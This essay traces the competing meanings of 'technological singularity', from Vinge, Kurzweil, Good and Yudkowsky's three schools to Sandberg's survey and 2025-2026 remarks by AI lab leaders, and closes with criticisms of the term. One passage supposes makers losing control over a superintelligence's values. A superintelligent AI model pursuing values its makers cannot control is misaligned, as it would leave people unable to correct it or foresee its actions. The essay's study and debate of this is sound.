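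"Essential singularity" is also a technical term in mathematics. In any region around such a point, however small, the function comes close to every possible value, so it varies wildly instead of simply heading for infinity. If Ulam meant the term in this sense, he was describing unpredictability more than endless growth, but he may have meant "essential" in the ordinary sense.

Vinge tied the word to superhuman intelligence. In 1983 he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and he compared the resulting transition to the "knotted space-time at the center of a black hole" (quoted in Klainerman, 2026, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*). Vinge (1993) noted that von Neumann seemed to have been thinking of normal progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he argued, there would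 only be a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed.

Vinge thought science fiction writers noticed the problem first. They had once set galactic empires millions of years ahead, but now found an "opaque wall across the future" that hid even interplanetary ones. He thought the singularity could come from people with amplified intelligence as well as from AI, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

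Kurzweil popularised the word with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, but his main idea was the "law of accelerating returns". As Sandberg explains in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), Kurzweil held that each stage of technology supplies better methods for creating the next and that success attracts more resources, so the growth rate rises. He also held that when one technology reaches its limits, another takes over. In his model, knowledge grows faster than any ordinary exponential but is finite at every date.

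Kurzweil doubted that knowledge could become infinite, so he looked for a reason why its growth would stay finite, and he found one in networks. If the value of the internet to each of its n users grows only with log n, its total value is n log n. When the number of users rises from a thousand to a million, the value to each user doubles and the total rises 2,000-fold, compared with a millionfold under a rival formula in which the total is n². Sandberg points out that Kurzweil's model stays finite only because it assumes that computing resources grow at a fixed exponential rate, whatever people learn. If new knowledge also increased those resources, the model would reach infinity at a finite date.

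By 2010, "singularity" could simply mean Good's intelligence explosion. Chalmers used it that way in *The Singularity*, and LessWrong Wiki's *Singularity* treats his argument as a defence of an intelligence explosion. His conclusion requires neither infinite growth nor an unforeseeable future.

### Three schools and nine meanings

Yudkowsky (2007) sorted these ideas into three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim.

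| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technological change feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than people expect from the past. | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then be different in kind. | Nobody can predict that future without being as intelligent as the minds that shape it. |
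| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | More intelligent minds can use their intelligence to become more intelligent still. | The process runs away and creates superintelligence before it reaches physical limits. |

Yudkowsky thought that the core claims support one another but that the strong claims tend to conflict, and he complained about people who mash all three into "Singularity paste". An example for each pair shows how they come apart:

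- **Accelerating change and the event horizon.** Suppose somebody extends Moore's law to predict the computers of 2099. If technology follows smooth curves, this is a reasonable forecast. If nobody can foresee what superhuman minds will do, it is worthless from the day they arrive. Computers could also keep getting exponentially cheaper without anybody ever building a superhuman mind.
- **Accelerating change and the intelligence explosion.** If chips double in speed every two years, ten doublings take 20 years. If AI systems take over the research and do it ten times as fast, the same doublings take two years, and anyone who trusted the old curve will be 18 years out. Technology can also accelerate because there are more researchers with better tools, even if no mind becomes more intelligent.
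- **The event horizon and the intelligence explosion.** A mind far beyond ours that could not improve itself might make the future very hard to foresee, but it would not cause an explosion. The strong claims conflict because a runaway process is itself a prediction about what superhuman minds will do. If we can foresee nothing about them, we cannot say that they will design successors.

Sandberg found nine meanings in use. Three of them match Yudkowsky's schools, and the others are:

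- technology that speeds up the development of better technology;
- the arrival of superintelligence by any route;
- a shift to a new form of organisation, such as a society of posthumans;
- a crisis that growing complexity brings on;
- the inflexion point at which progress stops speeding up and begins to slow down;
- infinite progress in a finite time, which he says few people, if any, consider plausible.

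Some of the models in his survey do not require acceleration. Suppose machine ability rises by one point a year, and all humans lie between 100 and 104 on the same scale. Few people will care whether a machine is at 40 or 60, since it is useless for their work at either level. Once it reaches 100, it passes everyone, from the least able person to the most able, within four years. This would look like a sudden leap, although the machine had improved at a steady rate throughout.

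Using "singularity" for the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve almost reverses the popular meaning, because progress slows after that point. One researcher in Sandberg's survey fitted such a curve to the history of physics and found its midpoint in 1925, so by this definition the singularity in physics would have happened about a century ago.

Historical data have not shown which meaning is right. Theodore Modis collected a list of turning points in the history of the universe and found that they best fitted a curve that we are now about halfway up. Kurzweil plotted the same data and concluded that the rate of major shifts was doubling every decade. World population once seemed to be heading for a true mathematical singularity, which a well-known 1960 calculation dated to November 2026. But population has grown more slowly than that curve since about 1970 and is now only about eight billion.

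### What AI leaders meant in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, Elon Musk said that we were "on the event horizon of the singularity". In June, Altman (2025) wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that we were past it. His essay contains all three of Yudkowsky's ideas. The event horizon is Vinge's idea, at least in name. Altman also describes progress as "one smooth curve", which is accelerating change, and calls the use of today's AI tools to build better ones a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", which is the beginning of Good's loop.

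Accelerating change fits the essay best, because Altman goes on to make forecasts, which he could hardly do if the future were unpredictable. He expected systems with novel insights in 2026 and, perhaps, useful robots in 2027, and he was confident that people would still swim in lakes in the 2030s. A more charitable reading draws on the physics of black holes. Someone falling into a very large one would notice nothing special when crossing the event horizon, but could never get back out. Altman may have meant that the change is now irreversible, which is a separate claim from any of the three.

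Fortune (2025) took Altman to mean that humanity had passed the point "at which AI begins to improve itself". The mathematician Klainerman also treats the event horizon as the start of autonomous self-improvement, but denies that AI has crossed it. His example is AlphaEvolve, which proposes changes to algorithms, including some that help to train its own language model. He considers this still very different from a system that sustains its own improvement without people. Altman's essay also distinguishes present tools from an AI that rewrites its own code autonomously, so the two men disagree less about the present than Klainerman suggests. They disagree more about the future, because Klainerman expects people to keep supplying the major new ideas in AI.

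Others objected to the word "gentle". In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz welcomed the essay but complained that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine, when by default it would not be.

In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* collected remarks from the heads of the leading laboratories:

- Altman had said on a podcast the month before that "we are now, like, in the singularity". The quotation does not indicate which meaning he had in mind.
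- Musk said that AI was already superhuman at many things and that we were in the singularity. This is closest to the arrival of superintelligence, though being superhuman at many things falls well short of Bostrom's "virtually all domains of interest".
- Demis Hassabis said we were "standing in the foothills of the singularity". This suggests a gradual approach to something that has not yet happened, and fits accelerating change better than a sudden break.
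- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers "the AI exponential". This is accelerating change, under a name that does not suggest infinity.

Axios itself defined the singularity as the moment when machines begin accelerating their own evolution, which is the intelligence explosion. It also reported that people still choose the research goals and check the results, and that no company has achieved full recursive self-improvement. Whether the singularity has started under this definition depends on how much of the work machines must do themselves for it to count, and the same is true of recursive self-improvement.

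### One word for several claims

People were already complaining about the word's ambiguity in the 1990s. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) describes a debate he organised about Vinge's idea. Bostrom, one of the thirteen commenters, imagined that progress became extremely fast and superintelligence arrived, but the future remained fairly predictable. He asked whether people should then say that there had been no singularity, or that there had been one and Vinge had misdescribed it. He thought the question was purely verbal but worth settling so that people did not talk past one another.

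Hanson and Yudkowsky did not settle which meaning of "singularity" to discuss. In a thread headed *Singularity*, Hanson said he had asked about Vinge's concept in particular to avoid an "elephant that becomes all things to all people". Yudkowsky replied that Vinge had noticed the singularity, not invented it, so the proper subject was what would really happen on Earth. But this assumes that there is only one event to notice. If Kurzweil expects a smooth curve and Vinge expects a wall, they are predicting different things, and we cannot decide which prediction to call "the singularity" by studying what happens on Earth.

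### Predicting what nobody can predict

Hanson and Bostrom also objected to the idea that the future would be unknowable. Hanson argued that the future gets gradually harder to foresee the further ahead we look, as it always has, and that describing the singularity as a wall discouraged people from thinking about what would come after it. Bostrom added that if people could know nothing about the world after the singularity, they would have no reason to try to influence it for the better.

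In *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) replied with the more moderate claim that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier advances. He added that he enjoyed speculating about such progress. Hanson (1998) accepted that Vinge had not literally meant "unknowable". But in a later message, which Lorrey (1998) quotes, Hanson complained that the concept now seemed to amount to "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

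If the future after the singularity is strictly unknowable, Vinge had no basis for describing it, but if it will only be harder to understand, it is less clear why the change deserves a special name.

A reasonable position lies between the two. A weak chess player can't predict Deep Blue's next move but can predict with some confidence that Deep Blue will win. In the same way, we might foresee that superhuman minds would achieve their aims without foreseeing how. The chess prediction works because everybody knows that Deep Blue's goal is to win. Bostrom thought that much would likewise depend on what a superintelligence valued, and that its makers might be able to influence this. If they could, the future would be easier to predict than Vinge's wall suggests, though it might be nearly as unpredictable as he feared if they lost control of those values.

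### Borrowing from mathematics and physics

Another criticism is that the word makes speculation sound like a scientific result. Modis recalls that the makers of a BBC science programme reserved the word for mathematical functions and phenomena such as the big bang, and found even his cautious work too speculative. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* notes that mathematicians use the term where a growth rate goes to infinity, whereas Kurzweil's charts mostly show exponential growth.

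The writer Kevin Kelly made the strongest version of this point in his essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*. Kelly argued that an exponential curve has no special point, and that the place where it seems to take off depends on how one draws the chart. If a quantity doubles every year, it will be about 1,000 times larger in ten years and was about 1,000 times smaller ten years ago. This is true on every date, so a steep rise always seems to be just ahead.

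Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, answered that the metaphor refers to the event horizon around a black hole, not to a point of infinity, and that seeing past the horizon is difficult but not impossible. This answers the complaint about infinity but not Kelly's, because a black hole's horizon is in a definite place, while on a smooth exponential the limit of what people can foresee moves forward as they do. Altman conceded this when he wrote that the curve always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Kurzweil could date the singularity only by adding a criterion to the curve, such as the point at which machines overtake people.

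Sandberg regrets that the word has led people to assume, mistakenly, that every version of the singularity involves infinity, and to dismiss them all as unphysical. Even a theory that does produce an infinity can be useful. Engineers rely on Newton's theory of gravity, although it gives an infinite force between two point masses at zero distance.

### Comparisons with religion

Modis describes believers in the singularity as a cult. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* compares Yudkowsky's beliefs to a geneticist's belief that Jesus rose from the dead, and expresses astonishment that smart people accept such things. Bess argues in *Appendix L* that Kurzweil's story, in which mind eventually fills the whole universe, rests on faith and could never be verified or refuted, because nobody can stand outside history to check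 it.

Some believers use language that invites the comparison with religion. In his contribution to the 1998 discussion, Yudkowsky called the final stage of the singularity the "Techno-Rapture" and said his first allegiance was to the singularity, not to humanity. By 2007, he was complaining about people who had picked up none of the three theses and dismissed the whole subject as "geek religion".

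Bess's criticism is fair as far as it concerns the purpose of the universe. It does not apply to Good's argument, which has testable premises, such as that better AI systems speed up AI research. A belief can resemble religion and still be true, but the resemblance is a good reason to check whether people hold it for bad reasons, since a promise of immortality is attractive whether or not it is true.

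### Signs that fit any outcome

The signs of a coming singularity can be so vague that almost any progress seems to confirm it. In 1993, Vinge listed the automation of higher-level jobs and the faster spread of new ideas as signs, but ordinary progress would also bring both. Altman's essay is even harder to contradict because he writes that in the singularity "wonders become routine", so both astonishing advances and people soon getting used to them count as evidence for it.

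Precise dates do not necessarily help. Sandberg reports a formula for the years in which humanity takes a fundamental "mindstep":

year n = −30,629 + 98,048 × (1/4 + 1/4² + … + 1/4ⁿ).

The mindstep formula gives roughly 1926, 2021 and 2045 for steps four to six, and the steps converge on about 2053. The formula rests on five data points, and with some flexibility about what counts as a mindstep, one could find an event to match almost any year. The appearance of ChatGPT in 2022, a year after the date for step five, is therefore weak evidence for it.

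In Vinge's defence, he also described what would happen if the singularity never came. If machines could not take over the design of better hardware, computers would stop improving in the early 2000s, and people would be left with very powerful machines that never "woke up". This would seem like a golden age but also be the end of progress. Computers did keep improving, but this is weak evidence for his view because anyone who expected ordinary progress would have predicted it too. His deadline of 2030 is a better test, because he will have been wrong by his own account if no superhuman intelligence exists by then.

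The three schools can also be tested separately. If change follows smooth curves, forecasts based on them should come true. If an event horizon is approaching, forecasts made a year ahead should be getting worse. Researchers can test for an intelligence explosion by measuring whether each improvement in AI is leading to a larger one. The claim that we are "in the singularity" can't be tested until the speaker explains which of these they mean.

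### Whether to drop the word

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh used the word for runaway self-improvement by machines, and gave several reasons to doubt that it will happen. One is that human intelligence is not a special point on the scale, so there is no reason to expect passing it to set off a runaway process. Another is that being good at a task differs from being good at improving one's ability to do it. Walsh still allowed that machines might become superhuman, but thought people might have to do much of the programming. Vinge would call that outcome a singularity and Walsh would not, even if they agreed on what had happened.

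People have tried several alternatives to the word "singularity". Max More, who took part in the 1998 discussion, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". The Singularity Institute, which had defined the singularity as the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. Many researchers now write "intelligence explosion" instead. That term also has competing definitions, but it at least refers to a particular process, so people can ask what drives it. Davidson and colleagues, for example, separate the contributions of software and chips.
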